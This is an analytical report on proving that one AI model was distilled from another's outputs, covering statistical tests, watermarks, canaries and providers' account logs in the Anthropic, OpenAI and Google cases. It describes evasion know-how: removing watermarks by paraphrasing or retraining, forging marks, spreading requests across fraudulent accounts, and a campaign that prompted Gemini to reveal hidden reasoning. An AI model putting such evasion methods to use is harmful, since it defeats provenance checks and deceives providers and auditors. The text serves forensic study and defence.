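Rawat and colleagues use this test only when they already know the teacher. For detection, they use the margin threshold, which sets a more demanding null hypothesis but can still fail when the teacher is unfamiliar. When Jang and colleagues retested DistillDetect with the true teacher missing from the pool, the margin between two wrong candidates gave a p-value as low as 1.3 × 10⁻⁷⁸ after correction for the number of candidates. SCOUT's lowest p-value in the same experiment was 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. SCOUT avoided false accusations because its significant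 results did not point to the same wrong candidate on both prompt sets.

The choice of null hypothesis also matters when researchers measure how similar models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that different models often give overlapping answers, even to open-ended questions. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts. They used a stricter baseline, pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. The original study's pairs passed two to three times as often, so their similarity exceeded the stricter baseline, but much of it came from answering the same question.

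### The missing comparison

The right comparison for Birch-2 is the model that Birch would have built without Alder's answers, with everything else unchanged. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, explain why outsiders cannot make such a comparison. They discuss a related problem, in which the owner of a text x wants to prove that a model f trained on it. The owner has to show that the test rarely accuses a developer who did not use the text. That false positive rate is

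$$\text{FPR}=\Pr_{f\sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

Here $D_0$ is the developer's training set without x, T is the test's score, and S is the range of scores that count as positive. The probability is over repeated training runs on $D_0$. An outsider has one finished model, does not know $D_0$ or the training procedure, and could not afford the runs anyway.

The usual substitute is to run the test on other texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. Those articles cover different events, so the model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to training. Even perfectly matched articles could give the wrong false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would, through chance in training, predict well without having seen it, while no model predicts the comparison texts well. The test would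 appear to have a false positive rate of zero, but the true rate is 50%.

An author could also compare the published text with a version that might have been published instead. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages all use the name. Releasing a popular chatbot changes other models' training data in the same way, since its answers spread through web pages and other developers' datasets.

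Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof: randomly chosen strings planted in the text, watermarks, and word-for-word extraction of long passages. In a distillation dispute, extraction would mean getting Birch-2 to reproduce a long answer that Alder had served only to the suspicious accounts. *Artificial Hivemind* reports that different models sometimes produce the same wording independently, so the answer would have to be distinctive.

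### Experiments that supply the comparison

Ai2 publishes enough about its models for other researchers to train one with and without particular texts. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and added one from each pair, chosen by coin flip. Ai2's original run used the same data except for the passages these documents replaced, so it showed how the model behaved without the added documents.

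Seeing a document once in training left a small but consistent trace. In the main group of pairs, the added document gained more in predictability than its partner 85.4% of the time. But with a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents, the comparison detected only 3.8% of the added ones. Training on a collection was far easier to detect, with thirteen matched pairs giving an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. The test needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public checkpoint instead of Ai2's matching run, and DistillDetect usually has to rely on this weaker kind of reference.

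Larger collections reduce random noise but not systematic bias. Banaei and colleagues found that scientific papers neither model had seen became more predictable, by 0.042 natural-log units per token, because the new model had trained on similar papers. Training on a specific paper added only 0.023 more. By analogy, a student that learns long mathematical reasoning from one model may get better at predicting every model's long reasoning. Comparing candidates cancels a gain they all share, but not one shared by only two or three.

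Retraining a model without a text also requires deciding whether to remove the text's near-copies. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained 128 copies of a model with 2.8 billion weights on news articles, many of which had near-copies in other outlets. They set a test for whether an article was in the training data to wrongly flag 1% of articles when the model had been trained on neither the article nor its near-copies. When a model had been trained on a near-copy but not the original, the test wrongly flagged the original 99.7% of the time.

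Liu and colleagues express this result as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a positive result occurs when the accusation is true than when it is false. It fell from about 62 to 1, the value at which a result carries no information. If π is the share of absent articles with a near-copy in the training data, the overall false positive rate is

$$(1-\pi)\times 0.01+\pi\times 0.997$$

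It reaches about 11% when only one absent article in ten has a near-copy. The test still reliably detected whether a model had seen some member of the family. A distillation test may have the same limits. It could show that a student learned from Claude or something close to it, without establishing which.

Other researchers try to avoid retraining. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) derives corrections for differences between the texts a model saw and the texts used for comparison. These corrections let researchers measure a test's accuracy more fairly, but only if they know which texts the model saw, and a secretive developer's training data is the point in dispute. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) limits the rate of false identifications across a set of texts. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025)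 generates text similar to the disputed data to substitute for the unseen examples that an owner often lacks.

A provider could get such examples more easily, since it owns the model that wrote the disputed text. Alder could rerun the suspicious accounts' prompts on the same version of its model, with the same settings, to get new answers that nobody else has seen. If Birch-2 had never trained on the original answers, it should on average assign the two sets equal probability, however much of Alder's style it had learned elsewhere. If it consistently assigned the original answers higher probability, that would be strong evidence that they reached Birch's training data. None of the distillation studies discussed so far tried this test, which would require Birch-2's token probabilities as well as Alder's logs.

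### Training shadow models

Chen and Du tried to supply the missing comparison by training 50 distilled and 50 undistilled models, known as shadow models. Like the suspects, they all started from Llama-3.2-3B, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the teacher, and each shadow model trained on a random half of the same 500 questions.

Chen and Du then measure how well each model f predicts the teacher's reasoning on question i, written $g_i(f)$. The shadows show which values are typical with and without distillation, and Chen and Du fit a bell curve to each group. A suspect's total score is

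$$\Lambda(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{500}\log\frac{p\left(g_i(f)\mid \text{distilled}\right)}{p\left(g_i(f)\mid \text{undistilled}\right)}$$

A higher score means that the suspect behaves more like the distilled shadows. With M undistilled shadows, of which k score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+k}{M+1}$$

With 50 undistilled shadow models, the lowest possible p-value is just under 0.02. At a significance level of 0.02, the test had a true positive rate of 1.0.

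This p-value of 0.02 is more informative than DistillDetect's 10⁻¹²¹ because it comes from models that had no access to the teacher's reasoning. Lowering it to 0.001 would require training 999 undistilled shadows. Training 100 shadows was practical for Chen and Du because the models were small and they trained only a small set of added weights in each.

The result also depends on how closely the shadow models' training matches the suspect's. Chen and Du's undistilled shadows were trained only on reference answers. In a real case, some should be trained on other models' reasoning, human-written solutions, and any public datasets the developer has declared.

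An easier substitute is to compare the suspect with existing models that have no known connection to the candidate. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) does this to find models fine-tuned from another model. Between 90% and 95% of the models the test flagged were derived from the suspected parent. But fine-tuned models inherit their parent's weights as well as its behavior, so these figures may not apply to distillation.

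### From a test result to a probability

A likelihood ratio can turn a test result into a probability that the accusation is true. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that Birch-2 trained on the outputs of Alder's model, and SCOUT then names Alder's model. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{new odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false positive rate}}$$

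In the experiment with maths students, SCOUT detected 18 of 19 teachers, about 95%, and produced no false positives in the 19 trials without the teacher. The 95% upper bound on the false positive rate is 14.6%, because a test with that true rate would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 19 independent trials (0.854¹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Taking the rate as zero would make the likelihood ratio infinite, and the accusation certain regardless of the prior.

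This bound gives a cautious likelihood ratio of 0.947/0.146, or about 6.5. SCOUT's result would therefore raise a 20% prior (odds of 0.25) to about 62% (odds of about 1.62), a 5% prior to about 25%, and a 50% prior to about 87%. It would be substantial evidence, but someone who began with little reason to suspect Birch should still think the accusation more likely false than true.

Even 62% is too high if the 19 trials are not independent. The students come from only four base models, three teachers and two prompt sets, so each student shares its teacher with five or six others. If SCOUT handles one teacher's style badly, it may fail on all of that teacher's students. SCOUT did produce many false positives at once when Jang and colleagues changed its filter setting. The table shows the effect of the number of independent trials, assuming no false positives and the same detection rate.

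| Independent trials | Upper bound on false positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a 20% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, one per teacher | 63.2% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 19, one per student | 14.6% | 6.5 | 62% |
| 299, a hypothetical larger study | 1.0% | 95 | 96% |

Treating the experiment as three trials is probably too harsh, since the students differ in other ways. But because it had only three teachers, a new study with more teachers would be more useful than one with many more students of the same three. The new study should also include models that had no teacher, which the existing trials lack.

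A test with a low false positive rate can still be weak evidence if it misses most true cases. The single-document test by Banaei and colleagues had a false positive rate of 1%, but its likelihood ratio was only 3.8, meaning it was 3.8 times as likely to flag a document that was in the training data as one that wasn't. If half the documents checked were in the training data, 79% of its flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of the documents were in the training data, and to less than 1% if 0.2% were.

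The prior should also rest on different evidence from the test. If the investigator started at 20% because Birch-2 writes like Alder's model, updating on SCOUT's result partly counts the same resemblance twice. Basing the prior on account records or the timing of a release would avoid most of that problem.

### Other explanations for a match

A match too strong to be a coincidence may still come from shared ancestry, a possibility Rawat and colleagues raised for GPT-OSS. For example, Birch-2 and Alder's model may both have learned from Cedar's model, which the investigator may not think to add to the pool.

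Birch may instead have downloaded a public dataset that contains answers from Alder's model. An investigator could test this by training a shadow model on that dataset and checking whether it matches Alder's model as strongly as Birch-2 does. If it does, the public dataset could explain the match without Birch having collected answers in secret. A much weaker match would suggest that Birch had another source, although differences in the amount of training could also explain it.

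The real teacher may also be missing from the pool because outsiders don't know it exists. If Birch used an unreleased model of its own, any outside test should name none of the candidates. But a test can strongly implicate the wrong model, as DistillDetect did when it produced tiny p-values for wrong candidates.

When a model has several teachers, no single one is the right answer. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, one of the public models that Rawat and colleagues examined, learned from code written by several reasoning models, including R1 and a large Qwen model, with prompts from OpenAI's o3-mini. If the two leading candidates are both real teachers, the gap between them may be small, and DistillDetect or SCOUT may identify neither. If one teacher's style dominates, the test may identify that one and miss a teacher that contributed more useful material.

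A developer can also have another model rewrite the teacher's answers before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that membership tests weaken when developers train on paraphrases, and concluded that such tests are insufficient on their own in a copyright dispute. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in their near-duplicate experiments. When the model had seen only a paraphrase with little shared wording, the test flagged the original 10% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Chen and Du restored a clear result for suspects trained on paraphrases by training new distilled shadows on paraphrased text, but this requires guessing how the developer rewrote the answers. A test that identifies the rewriting model instead of the original teacher is partly right, because the rewriting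 model wrote the text the student trained on.

A statistical match supports only one of the four claims in an accusation, the claim of use. It indicates that text from the named teacher, or from something closely related to it, probably entered the student's training. If the investigator has a suitable reference checkpoint, the match can also narrow down when this happened. It does not establish collection or identity, because the text may have reached the developer through someone else. Nor does it establish effect, because a few dozen examples can be enough to produce a match.

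## Can a provider mark its outputs so that training on them leaves evidence?

The tests described so far rely on resemblances that can have innocent causes, and nobody outside Birch can rule these out by building a version of Birch-2 that never saw Alder's answers. Alder can avoid this problem by making secret random choices in the text it serves, before anyone collects it, and later checking whether Birch-2 reproduces them. A model that never trained on the text can match those choices only by chance, and Alder can calculate how likely that is.

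### How a text watermark works

At many points in a text, a language model could continue with any of several equally good words, and a watermark is hidden in which ones it picks. In one common method, the provider uses a secret key and the last few words to split the vocabulary into "green" words and the rest, then raises the probability of the green ones. The split changes whenever the preceding words change, so readers don't notice any word appearing too often.

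Suppose the model has written "After dinner we went for a short" and gives "walk" and "stroll" a 50% chance each of coming next. If only "stroll" is green, adding 3 to its raw score raises its probability to about 95%. Researchers have used a boost of this size.

If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each point, an unmarked text of 200 words will contain about 50 green words by chance. For a text of N words and a green share of γ, the probability of at least G green words is

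$$p=\sum_{g=G}^{N}\binom{N}{g}\gamma^{g}(1-\gamma)^{N-g}$$

For 80 green words out of 200, this is about two in a million. Only someone with the key can do the counting.

Newer watermarks avoid changing the model's probabilities. A model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely words, and these "distortion-free" methods take the numbers from the key instead. In one version, the key and the preceding words give every candidate word v a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1. If the model assigns the word probability $p_v$, the software picks the word with the highest value of

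$$R_v^{1/p_v}$$

If "walk" and "stroll" each have a probability of 0.5 and their numbers are 0.6 and 0.9, they score 0.36 and 0.81, so the model writes "stroll". A word with a probability of one in ten thousand scores almost zero even if its number is 0.99. Averaged over all possible keys, each word appears exactly as often as it would without the watermark. The detector checks whether the words in a text have unusually high numbers.

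Both methods need places where the model has a real choice. After "2 + 2 =", there is nothing to mark.

### How a student inherits the pattern

If Alder's answers usually continue "went for a short" with "stroll", fine-tuning on them makes Birch-2 more likely to do the same. Over a large training set, Birch-2 picks up many small preferences like this one. Alder can use the watermark key, which Birch doesn't know, to test whether these preferences follow the watermark more often than they would by chance.

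*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) showed that researchers can deliberately train a student model to reproduce a watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues showed that a student also learns a watermark as a side effect of training on marked text, even when little of its training data is marked. They called the marked text "radioactive". In their experiment, a Llama 2 model wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and they fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures with different shares of marked pairs.

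An ordinary watermark detector worked poorly on the student's text because the student learns preferences only for word sequences that occurred in its training data. The researchers instead fed marked text to the student and checked whether its predicted next word at each position was green. When they could see only the student's text, they scored just the words that followed sequences common in the marked text.

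| What the provider can see of the student | It kept the outputs used in training | It doesn't know which outputs were used |
|---|---|---|
| Its predictions for any supplied text | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Only the text it writes | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

These p-values are more meaningful than DistillDetect's, because the key is random and has no connection to an innocent student. But the scoring must account for copying, because the marked text that the researchers feed to the student already contains green words, which the student may repeat. Sander and colleagues therefore counted each sequence only once and skipped sequences that had just appeared in the student's input. For a model that had never trained on marked text, the text-only test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ without these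 rules and 0.42 with them, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

The evidence also gets weaker when the split depends on more preceding tokens. In a text-only test, the average result was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two, and about 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often in the training data, so the student has fewer chances to learn each preference.

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, extended this work to reasoning traces. The researchers used a teacher model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 to generate solutions to maths problems with each of three distortion-free watermarks, including Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. They then fine-tuned a small Qwen model on about 2,000 to 2,400 correct solutions for each watermark. All three watermarks were clearly detectable in the students, with a p-value of 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for Meta's own. Students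 trained on watermarked solutions did about as well at maths as those trained on unmarked ones, so a developer would have no reason to suspect a watermark from a student's performance.

This was a favourable test, since the researchers checked each student on the same solutions it had trained on. A provider could repeat the test only if it had kept the outputs the student trained on and could get the student's predictions for them.

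### Claude's watermark and its stated purpose

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). The post says the company is adding the watermark to comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic had signed a code of practice that requires providers to mark AI-generated text. Neither the post nor the company's help page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, mentions distillation. Google uses SynthID-Text in Gemini, according to Meta's *TextSeal*. That paper proposes watermarks as a way to detect unauthorized distillation, but the proposal doesn't show that Meta marks its products' outputs for that purpose.

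Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) focuses on reducing how much data distillers obtain. Early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut that amount by 90 to 99 percent. A watermark could still help show where the remaining data went.

A watermark introduced for another purpose can also provide evidence of distillation, and the Meta experiment shows that SynthID-Text can pass to a student model. Claude's watermark is also present when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so spreading requests over several hosts would not avoid it. But it may transfer less well than the one in the experiment. Transfer could depend heavily on how many preceding words are used with the key, and Anthropic says only "a few words that come before".

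The watermark is also sparse in code, where most words have to be exact. Anthropic says the Chinese company MiniMax's campaign targeted agentic coding and tool use, so some of the most sought-after outputs may carry the weakest signal. For six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may also be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are, which a distiller could easily do.

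### Marks in weights, habits and scores

*WoE Wrote It?* (te Lintelo, Wu and Picek, 2026) describes a mark built into the model itself, for mixture-of-experts models. It is mainly meant for cases where thieves steal a model's weights and run it without the provider's watermarking software. The provider secretly picks three of the model's sub-networks (its experts) and trains them to favour a secret list of "green" words, which makes up a quarter of the vocabulary. To test a text, the provider runs it through its own copy of the model to find where those experts would have been active, then checks whether green words follow more often than the unmarked version of the model would predict.

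The researchers also had marked models write 40,000 passages and fine-tuned an ordinary Llama model on them. Llama has no such experts, but it still learned some of the preference for green words:

| Teacher | Student's texts flagged | Control student's texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 79.2% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 81.1% | 1.3% |

The control students were trained on unmarked outputs from the same teachers, using the same prompts. This makes the teacher's style an unlikely explanation for the difference, and it is close to the comparison that tests of unmarked outputs lack. The test also needs only text from the suspected student.

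The control rates are slightly above the intended 1%, and the researchers advise owners to include control students when setting the threshold. The test flagged up to 5.5% of texts from unmarked models when those models always output their most likely next word. All of the students' fine-tuning data came from the marked teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how well the mark survives when a developer mixes in data from other sources.

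Another kind of mark is a behaviour that the owner trains into the model, usually called a fingerprint. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint called PROSE, which affects how a model phrases its conclusions on one subject. For maths, the owner writes secret templates for how the final sentence relates a calculation to its result. The wording and numbers can vary as long as the structure of the meaning stays the same. The owner later asks a suspected model 100 new maths questions and treats it as a match if a language model judges that more than 22 of the answers fit a template.

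To test distillation, Sun and colleagues trained student models on 1,000 answers from a fingerprinted Qwen model. When 5% of the questions were maths problems, 57 of the student's 100 test answers fitted a template. With larger shares, the count levelled off at around 90. With no maths problems, the test did not detect the fingerprint, so a developer who collects answers only on other subjects would avoid detection.

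Five competing fingerprints failed at every share tested. Most of them rely on secret questions with prearranged answers, and a distiller is unlikely to ask those questions. One was a green-word watermark limited to maths, so a word-level mark can also fail to transfer to a student model, at least when the student is trained on so few answers.

PROSE has a weaker statistical basis than a method that uses a random key. Its threshold is set on the assumption that a model not trained on the marked outputs fits a template in at most 2.95% of answers, an estimate based on unmarked control models. But the templates come from natural ways of ending an answer, and another developer might happen to prefer one of them. The 2.95% figure would then be too low for that developer's model.

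A mark can pass to a student that never trains on the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the teacher only scored the student's answers, and the marked scores changed both the form of those answers and the student's solution strategies. A teacher used only as a judge usually leaves little trace, so this could help if the teacher's owner marked its scores in advance. For providers that cannot add a word-level watermark, *Asking Back* (2026) puts the mark in how the model interacts with its user. It warns that a distiller who discovers such a habit can filter it out or suppress it with prompts.

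### Canaries

A canary is a rare, randomly chosen item planted in the text. For example, Alder might randomly pick one of ten equally plausible names for a fictional town and have its model set some practice problems there. Later, Alder measures the probability Birch-2 assigns to each of the ten names in a sentence from one of these problems and notes where the planted name ranks.

Zhang and colleagues explain why the random draw makes this test sound. If Birch-2 never trained on the canary, its ranking of the names is independent of Alder's draw, so the probability that the planted name is among the top k of n names is at most k/n. This holds however Birch trained the model and whatever else was in its data. Birch-2 might rank one name first for some unrelated reason, but there was only a one-in-ten chance that Alder drew that name. Nobody has to retrain Birch-2 to find the false positive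 rate, because Alder knows which other names it could have drawn.

A single canary with ten variants cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so Alder would need several. Suppose it plants 20, each drawn independently from its own ten variants, and Birch-2 ranks the planted variant first for eight of them. An innocent model would average two. The probability of eight or more is

$$\sum_{j=8}^{20}\binom{20}{j}(0.1)^j(0.9)^{20-j}\approx 0.0004$$

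Five matches would be much weaker evidence, since an innocent model would get at least that many about 4% of the time.

Getting the student to remember the canaries is difficult. Banaei and colleagues found that a document seen only once usually leaves too faint a trace to detect, so Alder would probably have to repeat each canary in many answers. That repetition makes the canaries easier for Birch to find and delete. Canaries also have to be harmless, because ordinary customers may receive them. An invented town in a practice problem does no damage, but an invented fact in a medical answer could.

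Alder could also serve different variants to different groups of accounts. If Birch-2 is more likely to produce the variants that Alder served only to the 300 suspicious accounts, that would link its training to the outputs those accounts collected, which a match in style cannot do. It still wouldn't show who ran the accounts.

### How marks fade or spread

A mark cannot provide evidence about outputs collected before the provider introduced it. Anthropic made its accusations against Chinese companies in February 2026, but its watermarking commitment covers models launched from August 2 onwards, with earlier ones to follow. The watermark therefore cannot help test those accusations.

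Marks can also make a model worse. The mixture-of-experts mark made text 14% less predictable to another model, a common sign of lower quality. Average benchmark accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy on a coding test fell by 1.8. Distortion-free watermarks avoid most of this loss in quality, though they can make repeated answers to the same prompt less varied. Anthropic reports no effect on the quality of Claude's text in its internal tests.

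Later training can weaken an inherited mark. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on human-written text, the average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but a company would probably do much more later training. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* found that fine-tuning on normal text could remove a student's ability to produce the watermark. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the mark remained detectable after continued training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it further.

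Paraphrasing can also weaken a mark. When te Lintelo and colleagues paraphrased the marked models' own texts, the share they could detect fell from over 90% to 35% for OLMoE and 57% for DeepSeek. They did not train student models on the paraphrases.

A developer may pick up marked text from the public web without ever using Claude. A tiny p-value is strong evidence that marked text influenced the student model, but it doesn't show how the text got there. As more of the web comes from watermarked models, many new models may test weakly positive. Providers would then have to show that a student's signal is stronger than web text alone would produce, which would again require a comparison model they cannot build.

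Using a separate key for suspicious accounts would reduce this problem. Anthropic says Claude's watermark carries no information about the user or organization, which would rule out separate keys.

Someone might also forge a mark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* points out that an adversary could train a model to imitate a provider's watermark and then publish harmful text that appears to come from the provider. Text with a forged mark could end up in a developer's training data and make the developer look guilty of distillation.

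### Checking the key

If only the accuser holds the key, nobody else can verify its result. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's watermark and that AI labs tightly control their keys and detectors. They have good reason to, since anyone with the key could forge the watermark or edit a text until it disappeared. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to eligible organizations, including regulators and independent researchers. But the detector checks whether a passage carries Claude's watermark, and that kind of test worked poorly on student models in the 2024 experiments. An outside examiner would need to score a student model's predictions with the key, or have Anthropic do so under supervision.

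The examiner would also have to rule out cheating by Alder. If Alder tried 1,000 keys on Birch-2 and reported only the best, it could expect a p-value of about 0.001 by chance. It could also check which canary variants Birch-2 assigns the highest probability and then claim to have planted those.

Alder can prevent this suspicion by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file containing its key and canary list before Birch releases the model. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Alder can later show the file to the examiner, who recomputes the hash to check that the file hasn't changed.

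The hash proves when Alder fixed its choices, but not that it made them at random. Alder could have planted the town names that most language models already prefer, and an innocent Birch-2 would then match far more often than one time in ten. To rule this out, Alder could have an independent party make the draw from the list of variants. The examiner wouldn't have to take Alder's word that it served the canaries, because if nobody received them, Birch-2 could match them only by chance. The examiner should rerun the whole test instead of just inspecting the key, since a mistake like the copying error above can make an innocent model look guilty even when the key is genuine.

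## What do the provider's private records show, and where do they stop?

A provider can also look for evidence in its own records. For every request that reaches its servers, it can store the prompt, answer, account, payment method, time, and IP address. In February 2026, Anthropic used such records to accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic cited no tests of the companies' models.

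### Linking accounts to one operation

The total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a provider that checks one account at a time may see nothing odd. It has to look for what the accounts have in common.

Alder, the invented provider from which 300 suspicious accounts collected two million maths solutions, might first notice a few dozen accounts repeatedly using the same prompt template. Some of them share a payment card with other accounts, which Alder adds to the group, and many in the group use the same range of IP addresses. Alder then sees that whenever one account reaches its usage limit, another continues with the next problem on the same list. A shared address is weak evidence, since everyone in an office may have the same one, but if 300 accounts work through one list without repeating a problem, a single program almost certainly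 controls them.

Anthropic reports similar signs for DeepSeek: identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It interprets them as evidence of load balancing, which means dividing requests among accounts to get more answers faster and avoid detection.

Resellers known as transfer stations produce the same signs in their ordinary business. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes how they work. The operator buys accounts in bulk and runs a server outside China. Customers pay in yuan and point their software at this server instead of Anthropic's. The server forwards their requests to Anthropic, spreading them across the accounts, and replaces accounts before Anthropic blocks them. The customers include professors, students, hobbyists and tech workers. Shared cards and synchronized traffic may therefore show only that one reseller runs the accounts,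 while the requests come from many unrelated people.

The prompts can help separate those people, because a transfer station has to pass the prompts on for the model to answer, but the separation is difficult. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic does not say whether these accounts are among the 24,000, or how it decided which exchanges to count. The total includes other people's requests if Anthropic counted everything the accounts sent, or depends on how accurately it recognized suspicious prompts if it counted only those.

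### Linking the operation to a company

Anthropic made a larger accusation in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. According to a Reuters report based on the letter, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026), Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab for a campaign between April 22 and June 5.

| Company accused | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Stated grounds for naming the company |
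|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Not given | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Not given | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators, and timing that fitted its public product roadmap |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Reuters reports none |

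For the three February cases, Anthropic also cites matching IP addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners who saw the same actors on their own platforms. It has "high confidence" in all three attributions.

Anthropic relies mainly on request metadata, meaning information that accompanies a prompt. It doesn't specify whether this was a name someone typed at registration, an identifier that a company's software sends automatically, or something else, and the term could cover any of these. A typed name would be much weaker evidence than an automatic identifier, because account sellers routinely use other people's identities.

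Still, an impostor would have had little reason to pose as a senior Moonshot employee. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China, so a false identity with no connection to a Chinese AI company would have been safer. If the details match a real employee, it is therefore more likely that the employee accidentally revealed their identity than that someone impersonated them.

Identifying one employee does not identify everyone else who used the same group of accounts. Suppose Alder finds a Birch engineer's work email in the metadata of five of its 300 accounts. If the 300 accounts were all used to work through the same list of problems, the email is good evidence about the whole group. If they share only a payment card, the engineer may be one customer of a transfer station that serves hundreds. Even if the engineer sent every request, Birch may not have told them to. Interconnects'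 *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges probably came from a small team that much of the company's training staff knew nothing about.

The roadmap evidence against MiniMax is weaker on its own, since AI companies release models so often that a release will follow almost any burst of traffic. It would be stronger if Anthropic had written down in advance which release it expected and what the model would be good at. Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model, so it could have recorded such a prediction, but it doesn't mention one.

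Anthropic says it published its February post "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post contains totals, descriptions of the traffic and one prompt that approximates those Anthropic saw, but no logs, account lists, IP addresses or sample answers. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of the detection methods would help other distillers evade them.

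### OpenAI's memo and Google's report

According to The Decoder, Microsoft's security team noticed in autumn 2024 that accounts possibly linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts.

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the US House committee on China a memo titled *Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI*. It also released the memo publicly, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Reuters, in a report carried by The News, quotes OpenAI as saying it saw "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways around its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers". Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI described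 the methods as new and intended to evade its defences.

OpenAI also says it knows that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. It doesn't say how it knows in the sentence Reuters quotes. Traffic records can show that a program sent the requests, but they don't normally show who wrote the program. OpenAI might have seen the code if the employees asked one of its models for help with it, or it might have a source outside its logs.

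In part of the memo, OpenAI infers the users' purpose from how useful the answers would be. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Chinese model developers and university labs used its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors. Such usage is consistent with distillation, but worked solutions to hard problems are also useful to people who just want the problems solved.

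The memo seems to contain less information about scale than Anthropic's post. FDD's summary gives no totals for accounts or requests, and CNAS's comparison of the campaigns' sizes includes figures from Anthropic and Google but none from OpenAI.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day as the memo, describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. One instruction, quoted in part, told Gemini to keep the language of its thinking "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input". Google infers from the wide range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the reasoning traces, so the number of prompts is not a measure of how much useful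 material the sender obtained.

Google names no one and attributes such extraction attempts in general to researchers and private companies around the world. Yusuf Mahmood cited Google's report in written testimony to the House committee, which said that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. CNAS makes a similar claim in one passage but correctly notes elsewhere that Google did not identify particular actors.

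### Other reasons for heavy use

The Frontier Model Forum warns that each of the prompting methods it associates with improper distillation also has benign uses. The prompt that Anthropic published tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to give insights supported by "complete and transparent reasoning". A company that sells a data-analysis tool might attach such an instruction to every customer's question, and Anthropic would then receive tens of thousands of near-identical prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompt may look harmless on its own. It was suspicious because many variations of it arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts, but a transfer station could produce the same pattern if the tool's maker were its customer.

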